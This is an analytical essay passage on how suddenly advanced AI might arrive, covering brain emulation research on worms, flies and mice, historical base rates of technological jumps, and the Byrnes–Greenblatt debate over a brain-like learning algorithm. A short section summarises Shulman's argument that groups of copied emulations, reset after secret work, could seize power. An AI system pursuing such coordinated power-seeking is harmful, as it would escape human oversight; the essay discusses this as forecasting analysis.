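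Outsiders could follow all this and still not know when an emulation would work. The worm C. elegans is the best example, because the map of its nervous system has been available for four decades.

### What the worm projects achieved

OpenWorm, a volunteer project, started in 2011 with the published wiring diagram and a detailed model of the worm's body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its virtual worm can crawl, but that signals pass only from the neurons to the body. The virtual worm cannot follow a scent, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

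BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates the feedback between a worm's brain, body and surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. But the model includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its makers adjusted the connection strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings. Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for roughly 20 seconds, and the team's results suggest that predicting two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

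The main obstacle was that the wiring diagram shows which neurons touch but not what signals pass between them. Researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Some signals travel as chemicals that spread outside the synapses, which no worm simulation includes yet. Up to half of the synaptic connections also differ from one worm to another.

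This is a poor record for such a small brain, but it may make emulation look harder than it is. Most worm neurons don't fire the sharp electrical pulses that ours do, and worms rely unusually heavily on chemical signals outside the synapses. The field has also been tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

### What the fly models reproduced

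Flies have given better results. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu turned the new connectome into a model of more than 127,000 neurons. The team used a very simple formula for each neuron and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using the known response to sugar. They then stimulated particular neurons in the model and compared the effects with experiments on living flies, mostly on feeding and grooming. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

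That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring explains more of a fly's behaviour than one would expect from the worm projects. But the model's neurons fired only when stimulated, its synapses never changed, it left out most chemical signalling, and it had no body.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds shares, connected a fly brain model to a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The simulated fly cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). That page also lists 91 percent "behavior accuracy", but this appears to be the score from the 2024 circuit predictions, so it is little evidence of how well the body moves.

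Many more demonstrations followed in September, after researchers published the male fly's connectome, which had taken ten years to map and was the first to include both the brain and the nerve cord of one adult fly. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) reports that two days after publication a graduate student, with help from GPT-6 Astra, had the connectome steering a fly in the video game Minecraft. Others had it playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind such projects and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

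*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a worm's connectome connected to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network trained to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The trained network can make up for a brain model that is wrong or even belongs to another species, so a video of a walking fly is weak evidence of emulation.

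A more careful model appeared at a neuroscience conference in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how researchers linked the connectome to the muscles and sense organs its neurons serve, including 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as they do in live flies. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. This is better evidence than the walking alone because the model's neural activity also resembles the animal's, but it covers only movement, and nobody has yet trained a fly, scanned it and found the memory in the copy.

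### Mouse and human tissue

The MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in 2025, recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched films, and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected the tracings of only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from the neurons. The sample is about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. Having both recordings and a map of the same tissue is important because researchers can now check whether a neuron's shape and connections predict its activity.

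One team used recordings of this kind to build a network that accurately predicts how the neurons will respond to new films. The team trained it on activity rather than wiring, so it is a simulation in the roadmap's sense. Researchers can't extend the method to the whole brain, because light scatters in tissue and no current microscope can record the deeper neurons. They will have to infer what those neurons do from their structure. Another group found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which gives some reason for optimism.

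Researchers have mapped far less of the human brain. The largest map covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Simulating a network the size of a whole brain is less of a problem. In 2024 a Chinese team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The model reproduced broad patterns of blood flow seen in brain scans, but the team had estimated its connections statistically from the same kinds of scans. It did not contain any person's memories and could not have held a conversation.

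In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the lack of data to fit the models is a more fundamental limit. If level 4 is detailed enough, the world already has the compute for human emulation, and every new AI data centre increases the number of copies that could run on the first day. That makes a sudden arrival more likely than it seemed in 2008. If emulation needs level 6, compute will probably still be the last requirement to be met. Nobody can tell which level is needed until an emulation of a small animal works.

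### After a first success

The first human emulations would be no smarter than the people they came from. They would gain their advantage by running faster and being copied, and later perhaps through changes to their software.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by such copies. A company that needs another engineer copies one, so the workforce grows as fast as factories can build computers, and wages fall towards the cost of running a copy. Hanson guesses that the economy would double about once a month, growing some 4,000-fold in a year. He still expects growth to be spread widely, because no single project could make all the chips, power, cooling and buildings that emulations need. Typical emulations would run about a thousand times faster than people, so one doubling would feel to them like more than 80 years. People would see an extremely fast takeoff, even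 with no company far ahead.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives a reason to doubt that growth would stay so widely shared. Ordinary organisations waste much effort because their members want different things and don't fully trust each other. An emulation project could copy one skilled and loyal person thousands of times. It could train one copy and duplicate the result, or restore a copy to an earlier saved state after secret work. Copies who cared more about the group than about their own survival would accept being reset in this way, and competition would favour groups made up of them. Such a group could also keep an agreement, or seize power, more reliably than any human organisation.

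Which account fits better depends partly on which input arrives last. If compute comes last, the first project has one slow and costly emulation, and rivals have years to catch up while the economy adapts. If neuroscience comes last, the project in the earlier example has 11,000 copies at once, more than twice as many as the people who work in or near the field today. The suppliers in Hanson's account would still limit how fast that team could expand, but it would have a large lead in work that needs only thought.

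Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg similarly conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that scans of many different people are ready to run when the technology works. These two aims can conflict, because waiting for neuroscience gives time to scan more people but also lets the hardware overhang grow.

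Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the danger comes from poor computer security. An emulation is a file, so a thief could copy a person and force the copy to work, and a group that could steal computing time could run more copies of its own members. If owners can protect their machines, Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe and favour open research so that no one group gets it first. Open research could make matters worse if computers are impossible to secure.

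### Whether the research would lead to another kind of AI first

Some people have hoped that emulations would be a safer route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because they would start with human values. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that long before researchers can copy a whole brain, they may learn enough about parts of it to build an AI that borrows some of its methods. Such an AI would have neither a person's values nor a design that anyone fully understood. The roadmap lists brain-inspired computing as a useful result of partial success.

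One reply is that emulation needs detailed knowledge of neurons and synapses rather than a theory of how a brain learns, so a project could in principle finish without discovering anything an AI company could use. But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers need some understanding of higher functions to test their models and to know which data to collect. A team trying to find out why its emulated mouse fails to learn, for example, would be studying how brains learn, which AI developers also want to know.

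In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg accepts that emulation research might set off AI development but thinks this would be relatively good, because AI would then arrive before a large hardware overhang had built up. This reply was reasonable in 2010 but is much weaker now that companies have built huge data centres for language models.

Language models have also made much of the argument outdated, because they became broadly capable with little help from brain scans. An emulation researcher writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* began working on emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but is now less sure that it will help, because AI is advancing so fast. AI has already sped up emulation research by tracing neurons, and may speed it up further. But an AI that could work out the missing neuroscience by itself could probably also improve AI, so takeoff might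 begin before anyone had emulated a human brain.

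## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Only one paradigm for general AI has led so far, so there are no past cases of a new one jumping ahead of the old one. To estimate a base rate, researchers have counted jumps in other technologies, such as ships, bridges and explosives.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argues that jumps should be rare because a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to figure out than the invention itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Money strengthens this effect. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world without being able to take it over. The rival would have made huge profits for those six months, and the more powerful AI would be only a little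 stronger than the one it replaced.

The argument depends on three conditions:

- Several developers are competing. A team with no rivals may not release, or even build, the weaker version.
- They know beforehand that the invention will be valuable. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay for it, so value for money would not. If nobody knew about the threshold, nobody would spend the money in advance.
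- Performance improves in steps, so that most of the ideas, or half of the money, buys a useful part of the result.

Yudkowsky rejects the last condition. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed whether an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights would have anything like 95 percent of the ability. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it worked but had no useful output at that point. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 7 after 5,000 generations. At 1.001 times, they grow to about 148,000. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

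### Measuring a jump in years

The main attempt to count such cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020. They looked for technologies that might have jumped, chose measures with historical data, and worked out how fast each measure had been improving. They then calculated how far each new record was ahead of schedule:

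jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly progress − years since the old record

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, jumped ahead of their trend in 1987. Until 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year. A material discovered that year worked at around 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and another worked at just over 90 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate, that 60-degree gain would have taken about 146 years instead of one, so the jump was about 145 years. This estimate uses rounded temperatures, and AI Impacts gives a figure of 140 years.

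The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation, which was a matter of judgement. They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. These are nine of the ten:

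| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
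| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 |
| The 1987 superconductor | Temperature | 140 |

The tenth was the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was far longer than any before it. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

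### Thresholds in nature

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Fission releases a kind of energy that chemists could not reach by improving gunpowder, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with a tenth of that mass would not have produced a tenth of the explosion. Also, by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

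Superconductors improved suddenly without a project of that size. Physicists had thought the accepted theory, which dated from 1957, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The superconductor discovered in 1986 was a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, and it was 26 years ahead of the trend. Much better ceramics followed within two years, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the earlier rate. The smaller jump in a new class of material therefore gave only a year's warning of the large one, and extending the old trend would have given none.

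Other thresholds are easier to predict. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft became faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they crossed roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed only ships would have been surprised, but Grace thinks people who watched rocket trends could have predicted the similar jump in 1957. For AI, this suggests tracking each paradigm by its own measure, such as the size of a brain map, even while language models are far ahead.

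Progress also tends to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. Language models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and then rose faster.

### How far the count can be trusted

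AI Impacts (2019) searched specifically for jumps, and it acknowledges in its notes on method that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that its sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The 32 percent figure is therefore a loose upper limit for technologies in general.

The choice of measure matters as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump. This supports Christiano's argument, since developers work hardest on what customers pay for.

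The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers use for the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the navy's record of ship sizes better.

A threshold of ten years is also very high for a field as fast as AI, so a study that uses it could miss the changes people most wanted to know about and report no jumps in AI. When METR first measured time horizons, they were doubling every seven months. Ten years at that rate is 17 doublings, so to count as a jump, a model would have to go in one step from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. The move to reasoning models was worth only a little over a year of progress and would not have counted. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, did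 not count either. It was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was two years long.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, a rate of 24 percent, much higher than the "extremely low base rate" that AI Impacts had assumed in an earlier article. If a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate falls to 8 percent, which Sempere rounds to 10. Since 1750, technologies that had a big jump took an average of 88 years to reach their first one, which implies about a 1 percent chance per year.

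These figures are mostly judgements based on Wikipedia articles, and Sempere suspects that an interest in jumps produced some false positives. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, and that a broad field is more likely to contain a jump. In Sempere's data, however, big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow fields.

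Another commenter objected to the exercise itself, arguing that people can find a smooth curve behind almost anything in hindsight, but that a trend followed by only a few specialists doesn't warn everyone else. European ships may have improved steadily, for example, but that gave the Aztecs no warning.

### The human–chimpanzee comparison

Even a well-measured base rate would not settle whether AI will jump ahead of its trend if intelligence is unusual. The best-known reason to think it is comes from human evolution. Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at five to seven million years ago and the difference in their DNA at 1.2 percent, yet only humans build reactors. If a fairly small change to a brain made such a difference, a small change to an AI might too.

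Christiano answers that evolution, unlike AI companies, never selected for skill at science or technology. Simple changes that would have improved those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years, whereas AI developers should find and adopt such changes one at a time. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, until its species can pass knowledge on through culture. AI companies already keep their data and code, so they have no comparable gain left to make.

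Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined the answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but far from convincing. Culture may have its own threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts about ten generations on average. At 95 percent it lasts 20, and at 99 percent 100, so a small gain in memory or attention can greatly increase what a group retains. People also overlook useful ideas, as when AI researchers dismissed neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Ngo put only a 30 percent probability on the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement. Growing compute could make such an oversight worse, because an idea found late can run on more hardware.

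Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of sudden takeoff, thinks the comparison shows that some designs generalise very widely after a small change, regardless of what evolution selected for. But he conceded that systems like GPT-3 might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, because they learn shallow patterns across many subjects at once. He did not extend this concession to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a game without being given its rules. His view of how sudden takeoff would be therefore depended partly on the kind of AI.

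### What developers and governments have assumed

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume that general AI abilities will not jump far ahead while compute and research effort grow gradually. Their plan relies heavily on this assumption, which lets them test safety methods on each generation of models and prepare only for abilities that could appear in the next few. They still allow for very fast progress in calendar time, since AI might speed up the research itself.

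The plan is for AI that learns the way today's models do. Shah and colleagues expect this paradigm to keep its lead because it has trained staff, investment and data centres, which a rival paradigm could not use as efficiently. That would reduce the hardware overhang for a new paradigm. But if nearly all the money and talent stay with language models, few developers will compete to improve the alternatives, and Christiano's argument is weakest when there is little competition.

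The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but possible, and that the evidence is highly limited. It says a breakthrough could take years to pay off, partly because engineers would have to adapt it to existing hardware. It also says that some new algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. This could delay their discovery, but it could also make small experiments a poor guide to what a large run will do.

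### A base rate for a new paradigm

Sempere's figures suggest that a new AI paradigm has a 10% to 25% chance of a big jump, depending on how strictly a jump is defined. These rates cover a technology's whole history, so they should be too high for any particular moment. But in at least six of AI Impacts' ten events, a new kind of technology overtook an old one, as when aircraft overtook ships. Jumps may therefore be more common when a new paradigm takes the lead. Nobody has counted how often a new paradigm took the lead without a jump, a question Grace left open, so the size of both corrections is unknown.

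Sempere raised the estimate for AI to 30 percent but admitted having no principled method for the change. Because this starting estimate is so poorly supported, even modest evidence about a particular paradigm should outweigh it, such as whether small training runs predict the results of large ones or whether anybody is paying for the weak versions.

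## A brain-like learning algorithm found by a small group

The hardest jump to foresee would be one that needs an idea but hardly any money or hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes the fullest recent case for such a jump in his essay "Foom and Doom" (2025, with additions in 2026). He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, however far companies scale them, and that a small group will instead work out a learning algorithm like the brain's. The group would need only the rules by which a brain learns, whereas whole brain emulation requires copying someone's brain. The system would start out knowing nothing.

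These are his estimates:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time until the new paradigm arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Hardware for human-level AI | About one gaming graphics card |
| Length of a full training run | A couple of weeks |
| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

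Byrnes offers most of these numbers as guesses, and several are based on views about the brain that he defends elsewhere. But the steps of his argument fit together, so readers can see which ones his conclusion depends on.

### The cortex as proof that the algorithm exists

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. People with this brain design have invented farming, science and rockets, so an algorithm that can learn to do these things must exist. It must also be fairly compact, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

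Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes argues that if one theory were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a system that does everything a cortex does.

Many readers of the essay objected that the brain isn't simple. One estimated that about a megabyte of genetic code describes it, but said even a short code may take people a long time to decipher. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, notes that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet these models took many years to develop. This is a good objection to the claim that a compact algorithm must be quick to find. But Byrnes allows up to 25 years to find it, so the dispute is mainly about how much work remains afterwards.

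Another objection is based on alternatives to the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2018. Researchers have built several, such as Mamba and RWKV, but they perform only about as well. One reader concluded that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. However, developers train all of them to predict text, so that task may be the bottleneck. Their similar performance is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm that learns in some other way.

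A third reader argued that because evolution keeps only changes that help right away, the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations, perhaps twenty, each useful without the rest. Developers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AI, and then spend years looking for the others. But engineers need not follow evolution's order. Steam engines developed from cruder engines that all worked, yet somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes accepts that early versions will work worse than later ones, but he expects them to be worse than language models too, and so to impress nobody until the work is nearly finished.

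### Training on a handful of chips

Byrnes guesses that human-level training would take a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each running at a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in a little over three weeks. One reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025, so this run would cost about $13,000. A single gaming card would take years, so the one-card estimate requires either that long a wait or an even more efficient algorithm.

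The lowest estimates also have a problem with memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each one needs a byte, the system needs 100 terabytes, the combined memory of about 3,000 high-end gaming cards. Byrnes bases his estimate on what he thinks the brain computes, not on a count of its synapses, but he does not argue for it in the essay, so it is probably the weakest of his numbers. Many companies and universities could still run a version that needed a thousand cards, but it would be too big to hide in a basement.

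Byrnes expects that when the algorithm arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems at human speed, which would be an enormous hardware overhang.

### Why so little work would remain

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years rests on a difference between imitation and learning from scratch. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system has to reach human understanding without imitation, as AlphaZero did in Go. Byrnes thinks that reaching this level is most of the difficulty. Anything that could stop the system from becoming superhuman, such as an inability to form new concepts, would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful research. Once it can do those things, a little more research and training should take it past people. There would also be several easy ways to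 improve it, including adding neurons, running it faster and letting copies share what they learn.

Fifteen people would do 30 person-years of work in two years, which matches the upper end of Byrnes's calendar estimate. At the lower end, a single training run might take a system from irrelevant to superhuman within a week. Byrnes contrasts this with the scenario AI 2027, which by his account puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Even 10,000 researchers would need a century to do one million person-years of work, so in that scenario AI has to do most of the research.

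Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff does not depend on AI improving itself. In AI 2027, takeoff is fast because research effort grows even faster than recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of making further progress. Byrnes instead assumes that recalcitrance will be low from the new paradigm's first impressive result onwards, so a small team making a constant effort could get from there to superintelligence quickly. AI might well do excellent AI research near the end of this period, but that would only shorten a takeoff that was already short.

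A claim Christiano made in 2018 partly supports Byrnes. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in machine learning within three years. They would have rediscovered most of what the field learned about algorithms in those 27 years with 60 person-years of work.

Language models also make the new paradigm less noticeable. A chatbot in 2022 had little competition, but an early brain-like system will have to beat language models at something before it can attract much money or attention. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with niche uses and only a few enthusiasts. Developers may also hold back the first strong versions because of safety or ethical worries, or the systems may become superhuman while developers are still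 testing them. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, with better chips and better chatbots, and without the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted.

### What would limit the rate of progress?

Christiano's usual reply to arguments like this is that speed, copying and scale are also available before AI reaches human level. Developers would use them early to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, so they would not produce a sudden gain later. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient. For takeoff to be gradual, something must slow it down by keeping a system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, while still allowing it to do impressive work, and he says he cannot see what that would be.

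Greenblatt suggests that the first version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that reducing this would take a while. In this scenario, companies would run the inefficient version in the data centres they built for language models, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP is right for the finished algorithm, a version 1,000 times less efficient would need about as much compute as GPT-4. Dozens of companies could afford that much compute, but a small group working in a basement could not.

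Byrnes replies that researchers will make the algorithm efficient while it is still a toy. Nobody starts a year-long training run if a few months of engineering would shorten it to weeks, and some people are already adapting brain-like algorithms to ordinary chips. He also predicts a "neuroscience overhang", meaning that once people understand the outline of how the brain learns, they can use some 100,000 existing papers on its details to fix whatever still works badly. Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that all of this would happen.

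Their disagreement about efficiency also affects what happens after human level. Greenblatt measures progress in standard deviations of human ability and guesses that, near the level of top experts, ten times the compute would add about 1.2 standard deviations. Going from a skilled person to something strongly superhuman is about 5.5 standard deviations, so it would take roughly 38,000 times as much compute. If the starting point is 2 × 10²² FLOP, the total is nearly 10²⁷, which the largest companies can already afford, so the jump could be almost immediate. With the same returns on compute, Greenblatt's less efficient version would need nearly 10³⁰ FLOP. Computing capacity would have to grow at its historical rate for another five or six years to reach that, so progress would be gradual.

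Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would produce useful systems earlier and smooth the takeoff. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the algorithm. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words learns to repeat them. Forcing Alice to repeat them would hardly help her understand. Greenblatt replies that training on other people's code makes language models better at many tasks, so they learn more than repetition.

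The new idea might also be a component that developers can add to a language model. This could make takeoff more gradual, because the first crude version would only slightly improve an existing product. It could also make takeoff sharper, because the combined system would start with a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and speed. In a discussion of this possibility, one participant put about a 10 percent chance on a breakthrough that takes AI from a much lower level to very powerful within a month. They put about 40 percent on a milder case, in which a paradigm change within the previous year has substantially sped up progress.

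### How much language-model algorithms have improved

Byrnes did not have a ready answer to Greenblatt's point about efficiency, and asked Greenblatt what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. If developers had needed thousands of small discoveries to make the transformer efficient, a brain-like algorithm would probably need them too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that developers mostly had not needed them.

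He relies heavily on an MIT study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and the researchers estimated that others in the literature explained less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of at least 220 that neither group explains.

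The rest came mostly from changes whose benefits grow with scale, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. Suppose transformers are 5 times as efficient as LSTMs in a small training run and 50 times in a large one. If companies adopt transformers and then build larger models, the measured gain rises from 5 times to 50 times even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

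Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's scores from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall. He roughly divides this fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips and 8 from better data. He thinks the data factor, the largest, would not apply to a brain-like system, because such a system would not depend on collections of human text. It would also need so little compute that researchers could test their ideas quickly.

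Byrnes concludes that people working on one approach get close to its limit fairly soon. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, and he doesn't consider it very strong either. The MIT study covers only the period up to mid-2023, and one critic listed 15 techniques from recent models that it did not test. Its experiments were also small, so they could have missed benefits that appear in large models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much faster progress in models from 2023 to 2025. It measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability, and it includes post-training.

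If Greenblatt is right that the first brain-like system will be 1,000 times too expensive, the time needed to remove that gap depends on which rate applies:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Basis | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms | 26 years |
| 3-fold | Usual estimate for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years |
| 16-fold | Lower MIRI estimate | 2.5 years |
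| 60-fold | Upper MIRI estimate | 1.7 years |

Only the fastest rate fits within Byrnes's two years. It is also the least suitable, because developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of better models, while the first group to build a new kind of AI has nobody to copy. Byrnes would reject the 26-year figure because he thinks progress on transformers was slow for lack of things left to improve, and that a brain-like algorithm will also be close to its limit by the time anyone notices it. But slow progress can equally mean that improvements are hard to find. Byrnes believes this about AI as a whole, since he thinks researchers have missed a far better learning algorithm for decades.

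The basement scenario faces another difficulty if the new algorithm, like the transformer, shows most of its advantage in large training runs. A group with ten chips may then see nothing remarkable and give up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such algorithms are a weak reason not to use past progress to predict how much algorithms will still improve. This caution applies to predictions on both sides of the dispute.

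### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

One of the oldest objections to Byrnes's view is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that discoveries this profitable and this late are rare (the base rates for jumps are low too), but gives examples such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, which remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that it might have been proved if companies had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, but not necessarily. He added that the long wait didn't show that the proof must be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

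On 20 November 2026, seventeen months after the essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

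The proof counts most against Byrnes's forecast, repeated in 2026, that language models would help with research in the way that Google or a programming library does. Alpöge guided the search, moving it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. But he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which a programming library could not have made. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair correction to reports that gave AI all the credit, but the role it describes for Claude is still closer to a collaborator's than an ordinary tool's.

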